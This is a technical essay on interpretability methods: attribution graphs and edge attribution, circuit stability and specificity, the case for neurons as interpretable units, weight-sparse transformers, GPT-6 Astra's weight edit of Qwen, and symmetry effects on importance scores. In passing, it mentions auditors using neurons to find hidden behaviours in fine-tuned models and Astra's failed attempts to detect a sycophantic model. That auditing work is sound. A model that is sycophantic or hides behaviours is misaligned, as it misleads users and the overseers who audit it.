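Because single heads and neurons often have several functions, attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use learned features instead. The researchers replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, whose units are meant to represent one feature each, and run a single prompt. They then hold the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is

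(activation of the earlier feature) × (virtual weight between the two features)

The graph has a node for every active feature and an edge for every contribution. Extra nodes represent the part of each layer's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. The researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges, then test what remains by changing features in the original model. Since the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

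### Weight times gradient is an edge attribution

Each edge in an attribution graph is an activation multiplied by a weight. The same product links circuit methods to the importance scores used for pruning. Suppose a layer computes y = Wa, and let δᵢ be the rate at which the metric M changes with output yᵢ. A small increase in the weight Wᵢⱼ raises yᵢ by aⱼ times as much, so at one position in the text the weight's gradient is δᵢaⱼ. Multiplying by the weight gives

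Wᵢⱼ · ∂M/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢWᵢⱼaⱼ

Cutting the edge from neuron j to output i for this one input, with the weight left unchanged, lowers yᵢ by Wᵢⱼaⱼ and M by approximately δᵢWᵢⱼaⱼ. Setting the weight to zero gives the same number because it is the same intervention as cutting the edge. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, accordingly uses one first-order formula for removing both activations and parameters.

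The weight's gradient sums δᵢaⱼ over all positions in a text, whereas an edge attribution can treat each position separately. EAP's edges are also usually coarser than single weights, since they connect whole heads and MLP layers. Even so, the pruning score of Molchanov and colleagues, the average of (gw)², is an average of squared edge attributions. Such scores differ from circuit methods in the contrast, the way they combine inputs, and the basis.

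An edge's estimated effect depends on the contrast, the state that replaces the normal one. Suppose a weight is 2, the activation it reads is 3, and δ is 0.5. Weight times gradient estimates the effect of setting the edge to zero as 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the activation is 2.8 on the corrupted prompt, EAP estimates an effect of only 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Both results can be right, because the edge matters to the prediction but contributes little to the difference between the prompts. Components that a model needs for any English sentence can therefore have high weight scores and be absent from a circuit.

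A score that combines an edge's effects across inputs can keep their signs or discard them. If removing an edge changes the metric by +1 on one input and −1 on another, the signed mean is 0 and the mean square is 1. The signed mean correctly gives the net effect on the dataset, but it hides an edge that matters on both inputs. Squaring reveals the edge but can't distinguish it from one that helps on both inputs or harms on both. Pruning methods largely have to discard the sign, because the average gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum. The average gradient of the logit difference need not be zero there, so circuit researchers can keep the sign.

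*Slaying the Hydra* shows that results depend on whether heads are ranked by how helpful their effects are or only by the size of those effects. Its removal score measures the damage from removing the top-ranked heads, where 1 equals the damage from removing every head. With exact patching, the average score was 0.64 when the most helpful heads came first and 0.56 when heads were ranked by size alone. With EAP, the figures were 0.56 and 0.39. A squared score, like a ranking by size, can put harmful heads at the top.

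The basis determines what an effect belongs to. Take the network y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again, with weights 3 and 1, where feature A is the input (1, 1) and feature B is (1, −1). An input that contains both is (2, 0), and the output is 6. If the output is also the metric, each weight's part in processing each feature is as follows:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
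| w₂ = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of the feature | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The weight scores are the row totals and the feature effects are the column totals. The score of 0 for w₂ is accurate, since deleting w₂ would not change this output, but w₂ takes part in processing both features. The column totals can't be worked out from the row totals. Calculating them requires knowing the feature directions, which transcoders and similar methods try to supply.

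### Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit can serve as a standard only if repeated searches find roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They measured agreement between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

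Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same generator and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. These averages are not fully comparable, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and drawing with replacement leaves out about a third of the original examples.

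Some of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

The settings mattered even more. On Greater-Than, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet each disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts. On IOI, the circuits from two methods shared a single edge, an overlap of 0.071. That result is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts, so neither was a good account of it. Méloux and colleagues recommend always reporting the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

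Better estimates help somewhat. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But they doubt that any estimator can remove the variation between phrasings. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and the two groups' circuits hardly overlapped. Models trained to have mostly zero weights also used different circuits for different templates.

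This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but averaging over a dataset may hide differences between prompts. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of phrasings, the average circuit can stay much the same even though no single prompt uses all of it.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that averaging can merge mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, a task that requires tracking which object is in which box. The entity-binding circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so these scores would not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition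 circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both.

They also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the examples by their patterns of edge attributions, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test whether each circuit is faithful to its own group.

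Faithfulness can be misleading on a single prompt. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt on which the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from the perfect score of 1 by 0.267, while that of a larger circuit differed by about 80. The formula divides by the change in the full model's metric, which is close to zero on some prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this variation mostly harmless because the circuit's output stays close to the model's.

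### Circuits for one task or for all of them

A circuit that returns reliably may still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples they kept the top 10% of units, and they defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP layers as the units and once with single neurons. The results with EAP-IG were nearly opposite:

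| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. This overlap may explain much of the lack of specificity, because removing several whole MLP layers damages a model badly on any task, and that damage can mask a more specific contribution from the heads. The low agreement between neurons may occur because a feature is spread over many neurons, so each has a small effect and slight changes can move it in or out of the top 10%.

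In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. The choice of method also affected the circuits found more than the choice of task did. For heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching, found circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

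### Effects that don't add up

Ranking components one at a time works only if their effects are roughly independent. Suppose two heads, a and b, each have the value 1 when they work and 0 when corrupted. If either head is enough for the task, the metric is a + b − ab, as in Ji and colleagues' example of redundancy. Corrupting one working head (noising) then has no effect, while restoring one head when both are corrupted (denoising) raises the metric by 1. If the task needs both heads, the metric is ab, and the results are reversed.

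Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is −1 for the redundant heads and +1 for the heads that need each other. In general it equals

Δₘᵀ H Δᵣ

where Δₘ is the change in the component's output, Δᵣ is the change in everything that reaches later layers by other routes, and H is an average matrix of the metric's second derivatives. This is the counterpart, for activations, of the cross terms that diagonal weight scores leave out. It disappears when the later layers respond linearly, and it is small when the two prompts are very similar.

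In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, one name mover has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575), but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.294). Four of the heads that back up the name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Conversely, nine heads that detect or track the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

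Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model find the right name when the circuit is intact, but push the prediction towards the wrong one when it is corrupted. For this reason, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Braun and colleagues found a similar problem with parameter components when an adversarial search undid the predictions of small circuits that had looked complete.

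*Slaying the Hydra* proposes scoring sets of heads instead of single heads, and holding some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate for the heads under test. Under ordinary scoring, the backup heads seemed more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. Averaging over different choices of which later heads to hold fixed reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

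The practical gain is less clear. The researchers trained a ranking on such sets, moving from large sets to smaller ones, and tested it on fifteen combinations of model and task. With one configuration per model, the ranking's removal score was 0.65, against 0.64 for exact patching of single heads ranked by signed effect. Subtracting the damage to other tasks reduced these scores to 0.48 and 0.47. The trained ranking's 0.48 rose to 0.54 only when the researchers chose the best settings for each task by that same score. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Speed is a clearer advantage, since training took 14 to 16 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B and exact patching took 97.

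### Using circuits to judge a weight score

The result of comparing the highest-scoring weights with the edges of a known circuit can be decided in advance. If the weight score uses the same metric, contrast, basis and way of combining inputs as the circuit method, the identity guarantees that the two will agree, so their agreement is no evidence that either has found a mechanism. If several of these choices differ, any of them could cause a low overlap. A useful comparison changes one choice at a time, for instance by ranking the same edge effects once by their signed mean and once by their mean square.

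The overlap also needs reference values. Suppose a score's top weights match a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.5. This could be a good match, since the circuits of Méloux and colleagues matched each other by only 0.561 when the data changed slightly. It could also be no better than a match with the wrong task, since EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 in Li and Subramani's experiments. The two figures come from different units and models, so a researcher would have to measure both again for the circuit in question, at the same size and level of detail.

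Overlap between two circuits is a weak guide to whether they function alike. Among the 136 pairs of variants that Rai and colleagues compared, the median overlap was 0.54 when each circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. The exact patching effect for a given pair of prompts is a firmer standard because it doesn't depend on which circuit is finally selected. Researchers can check a weight score against these effects one pair at a time, for single edges or groups of edges, before any averaging or selection.

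## The case that neurons or sparse weights are already the right units

Dividing a weight's effect among features requires a list of feature directions, and researchers usually train a second model, such as a transcoder, to get one. They could skip this step if the network's neurons were the right units. Every weight in an MLP layer leads into or out of one neuron, so if each neuron had a single function that a person could name, a high score on a weight could be traced directly to that function. Researchers at the startup Goodfire argue that neurons in ordinary networks come close to this. A team at OpenAI has instead trained networks with so few nonzero weights that little disentangling is needed.

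### Rereading the car and the dogs

The belief that networks pack unrelated features together comes in large part from InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over neurons for dogs. Cammarata helped propose this interpretation in *Zoom In*, but retracted it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If the network were storing the car signal in dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata says none does. He also never saw another circuit of this shape and knows of no other published example.

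*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team traced gradients and ablated connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera head-on, with its two sides symmetrical. The car signal passes through these neurons to the circuits that classify cars and to those that classify dogs. Researchers had mistaken them for dog neurons because they interpreted a neuron by having a program adjust an image until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contains far more dogs than cars, so the program kept producing dogs.

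Cammarata similarly reinterprets the neuron for cat faces and car fronts as one that responds to V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction.

These explanations make the neurons look much less arbitrary, but they don't separate the circuits. If the network uses the front-facing neurons to classify both cars and dogs, the weights leading into those neurons serve both classifications.

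A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In one, the features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, in a layer of two neurons, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would make both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Cammarata's rereading therefore removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition, but it does not change the mathematics of the toy model.

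### Less room, broader neurons

Cammarata's vision experiments are more of a challenge to superposition. Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He attributes the original difficulty to architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons seem even harder to interpret.

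He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If networks used superposition when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have shown the most superposition instead. In the most extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

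This result supports the view that neurons are natural units, but it doesn't contradict the pentagon. The toy model's five features are independent, so the network can't group them into a broader category, and it is trained to recover each one separately. Curves at different angles, by contrast, resemble one another and often serve the same purpose later in the network. A real network probably contains both kinds of features, and a language model that has to recall millions of unrelated facts may have less opportunity to merge features than an image classifier does.

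### Ninety percent of poles

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

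He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single thing. The second choice matters a lot because he explains most of the apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

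But a patient enough reader can connect almost any two things by a chain of this kind. 高 gives the example of a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers and ends up at broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Watching a neuron develop during training is a better test than looking at the finished neuron, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern has held up everywhere he has looked, but a claim that 90% of neurons are orderly needs a comparison with something that shouldn't be orderly.

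In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at every step, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

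To find each neuron's role in the network, they next traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then clustered these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

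- A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- Agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

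The simulation result is the most impressive because it concerns what the neuron contributes, not only when it is active. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast for a Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah would be a harder one.

None of these figures alone shows that neurons are better units than other directions. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are the natural units, it should have more modes and need a longer description. If random directions had nearly as few modes and nearly as short descriptions, the neurons' apparent simplicity would be a product of the method of description. A gap between the two is stronger evidence for neurons than any percentage for neurons alone.

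### How clean is clean

Reactions to the essay ranged from comparisons with great moments in science to disbelief. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects several doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

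A more specific objection to the claim of sparsity is that larger models in a family need more neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families.

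The number of neurons in a circuit matters more than their share of the total for anyone hoping to read the computation from them, and 286,000 neurons are far too many to read even if they are well labeled. The 2.9% is not obviously negligible either. In the small language model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, a rise in loss of about 5% was equivalent to discarding nearly three quarters of the training.

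The choice of model may also have helped. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't checked this in Tigges and colleagues' model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

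Shone and Dunlap (2026) take a middle position in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to mix unrelated topics if judged only by its inputs, but its output is coherent: it adds "John" when the text is about a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact.

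That last finding fits Li and Subramani's circuit experiments, in which neurons were specific to a task but each example used a largely different set of them.

Neurons are still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, and that they help auditors find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

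### Training most of the weights to zero

If ordinary networks are too crowded, one can train less crowded ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. This method selects weights by size, the oldest importance score, but does so throughout training, so the network has to learn a computation that works with the weights that remain.

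A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places. To test whether sparse connections gave simpler circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a target loss, and froze the other nodes at their average activation. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

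The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, individual weights are parts of the mechanism, and a person can say what each one does. One neuron in the first layer detects quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value, which gives the right closing quote.

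At a fixed total size, making a model's weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a worse language model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small maps that translate between the two models' activations. They call the results preliminary.

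Jacob Drori replicated the work and found that such circuits can be small and readable but unfaithful to the model they came from. The reason may be the same as for the deceptively small circuits of Braun and colleagues, since a trained mask also only has to find a subset that performs the task. Gao and colleagues did check that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruins task performance, but a circuit can pass that test and still be incomplete. Suppose an output is a + c, where c is nearly constant on the task's examples and corrects a on other inputs. Freezing c at its average doesn't hurt task performance, while deleting a ruins it, so a looks like the whole mechanism.

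At least one of the circuits has stronger support than a low loss in the pruned model, because it led to a surprising prediction that held in the unpruned model. To close nested lists, the model seems to average an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists on the unpruned model, it failed as predicted.

### Repairing a model by editing its weights

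In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* seemed to show that weights can be read directly. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks, with no tools, and it named the game that each had learned to play. When they asked it to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics without gradients, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the smaller model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

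The two results come from different methods. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the only networks Astra worked on from raw numbers alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems.

Reading the small networks was also easier than it sounds, because the inputs were labeled with their roles, such as "agent" or "obstacles", as Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming*. The agent's weights lay along the bottom row of the grid, so the agent had to be a paddle and the game Breakout. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to do the same kind of reading. A single weight is readable here because it connects to an input whose meaning is known in advance. Astra failed in all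 four attempts to spot a sycophantic language model from the weights alone.

The Qwen edit is more interesting for the question of units. The model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through Astra's logs to see how it cured this. Astra compared the activations on looping and productive texts and took the average difference as a direction, u, scaled to length 1. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Astra replaced w by

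w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes towards looping. Astra settled on α = 6, which reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. It applied this to 64 neurons in each of two layers, and each neuron's vector has 1,024 entries, for a total of 131,072 weights.

This doesn't make single weights the units, because the weights have to change together, along a direction. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (2, 1), the push towards looping is 2 and the push in the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1. The edit with α = 1 changes w to (0.8, −0.6), which removes the first push and leaves the second at 1. Deleting the larger weight instead gives (0, 1), which leaves a push of 0.8 towards looping and changes the perpendicular push from 1 to −0.6.

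Barry then showed that the particular weights hardly matter. He kept the two layers but let a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, choose the neurons and the size of each change. In a second version he also replaced Astra's direction with one from a simple repetition detector:

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
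| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, simple direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

An eighth of the weights had the same effect, so the 0.016% are not where looping is stored. The direction of the edit mattered much more. The unedited model scored about 9% on practice problems. An edit along a random direction raised this to only 12.5%, while Astra's direction raised it to 33% with α = 1 on every neuron in the two layers. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) accordingly describes the edit as a form of activation steering, which pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs. The edit also added no mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

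### Clean neurons with shared weights

If Cammarata is broadly right, importance scores become easier to interpret. Someone who finds a high-scoring weight can look up what its neuron does, and can rank neurons by adding up the scores of their weights. A neuron's modes would also show which kinds of input to score separately, so that averaging doesn't hide a rare function such as responding to the tornadoes.

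But each weight in an MLP layer connects a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that superposition occurs in the neurons but expects something like it in the stream, partly because the need for compression is much greater there. She also notes that VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

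A simplified version of the "John" neuron reads from a stream with two coordinates. Password cracking lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the Gospels along (0.8, −0.6), and the neuron should respond to either with strength 1. Its input weights are then the sum of the two directions, (1.4, 0.2). The 0.2 combines 0.8 from password cracking with −0.6 from the Gospels. Deleting it lowers the response to password cracking to 0.84 and raises the response to the Gospels to 1.12. Although the neuron has one clear function, this weight belongs to both contexts and is much smaller than either one's contribution to it. Each of the neuron's output weights also serves both facts.

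Weight-sparse training makes the coordinates of the residual stream more meaningful, since each neuron can use only a few of them, but it doesn't reserve a component for one task. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses 9 of them. An importance score could rank all 41 edges, but finding those 9 took a task, a mask and about a day of a researcher's work.

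## Do the scores survive changes of weights that leave the function alone?

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. If an importance score differs between these settings, it partly measures the choice of weights rather than the function.

Three kinds of weight change leave the network's output the same for every input. The simplest is to swap two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. Another, as in the absolute-value network, is to multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive c and divide its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) states both symmetries for networks with one hidden layer.

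Attention heads allow far more of these changes. A head compares a query W_Q x with a key W_K x′ by taking their dot product, so W_Q and W_K affect its output only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix G, and W_K by the transposed inverse of G, leaves that product unchanged. The matrices that compute a head's values and outputs can be changed in the same way, and whole heads can swap places. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists all of these changes. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads of dimension 64, so the changes inside heads give it about 144 × 2 × 64², or 1.2 million, independent directions in which its weights can move without affecting its predictions.

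### Rescaling a neuron

A network with a single ReLU neuron computes y = v·ReLU(ux). If x² averages 1 over the inputs, counting negative inputs as zero, and the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1, then the Fisher score of u is v² and the score of v is u². When both weights are 1, both scores are 1. Changing the weights to u = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the function the same but changes the score of u to 0.01 and the score of v to 100, a ratio of 1 to 10,000.

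Other scores change too, by different factors:

| Score | Change for u | Change for v |
|---|---|---|
| Size | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| Fisher information or gradient variance | × 0.01 | × 100 |
| Length of the next SGD step | × 0.1 | × 10 |
| Distance moved in the original run, with every checkpoint rewritten | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| Squared weight × Fisher information | × 1 | × 1 |

Size now ranks u far above v, while Fisher information and gradient variance do the reverse. The stability heuristic gives opposite results depending on how the rewrite is applied. If SGD continues from the rewritten weights, u moves less than before and looks more important. If someone instead rewrites the saved checkpoints of the original run, u has moved further and looks less important. Adam's steps stay about the same length because they hardly depend on gradient size, but relative to the weight's size, the step is ten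 times smaller for u and ten times larger for v.

Measuring stability between training runs also requires matching up the neurons first, because neuron 5 in one run has no particular connection to neuron 5 in another. Comparing their weights without this step is meaningless.

The last row of the table is the saliency of Le Cun and colleagues, with Fisher information in place of curvature. It passes because it estimates the increase in loss from deleting a weight, and setting u to zero raises the loss by the same amount in both versions. The weight-times-gradient score of Molchanov and colleagues passes for the same reason. The penalty in EWC, which multiplies each Fisher score by the squared change in the weight, also passes. A Fisher score by itself measures the change in loss per squared unit of weight, so rescaling the weights changes the score. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based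 on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) avoids this problem differently, by giving each weight a pruning score that depends on products of weights along paths through the network.

This argument first became prominent in a debate about generalization. Many researchers thought that a trained network would do better on new data if it sat in a flat part of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used the rescaling above to show that the sharpest curvature at a minimum can be made arbitrarily large without changing the function. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also failed, because it made every minimum infinitely flat.

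Researchers responded with measures that account for rescaling. One such measure, adaptive sharpness, considers each weight's movement relative to its size. This amounts to multiplying the curvature by the squared weight, the same correction as in the table. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still considered the general problem unsolved, because rescaling one neuron at a time could change other proposed measures.

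### Rotating a head

Suppose a head's query and key for one pair of tokens are q = (1, 0) and k = (1, 0), and treat these four numbers as the weights. The attention score is q·k = 1. Its sensitivity to each entry of q is the matching entry of k, so the importance score, which is the squared weight times the Fisher information, is q₁²k₁² for the first entry of q and q₂²k₂² for the second. The first entry therefore has an importance of 1 and the second has an importance of 0.

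Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The attention score is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but both importance scores are now 0.25. The weight that seemed useless now has the same score as its neighbour, and the total importance has fallen by half.

In both versions, each score exactly predicts the effect of deleting its weight. In the original, deleting q₁ lowers the attention score from 1 to 0, which adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 in squared error. After the rotation, deleting q₁ lowers it only to 0.5, which adds 0.125. Deleting q₁ removes a different piece of the computation in each version, so no accurate score for that deletion could be the same in both.

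In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) considers a matrix written as the product of two thinner matrices that share r ≥ 2 inner coordinates. Removing a coordinate means deleting a column of one factor and the matching row of the other. Kim proved that, depending on how the same matrix is factored, this deletion can change the product by any amount from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upwards, with no limit.

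The sharpness debate reached the same point in 2025. Adaptive sharpness had given inconsistent results on transformers, and da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attributed this to the matrices inside attention heads, which can change in more ways than rescaling without altering what the network computes. They redefined sharpness on a space that treats all equivalent versions of a network as one point. Their measure correlated with generalization in large vision and language transformers more strongly than any earlier measure they knew of. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes the same approach and proves links between this kind of flatness and generalization.

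### What all the versions share

The full Fisher matrix passes the test in a specific sense, because its estimate of the change in the predictions, ½δᵀFδ, is the same in every version. If a rewriting turns the movement δ into Jδ, where J is the matrix of its derivatives, then F turns into J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹, and so

(Jδ)ᵀ(J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹)(Jδ) = δᵀFδ

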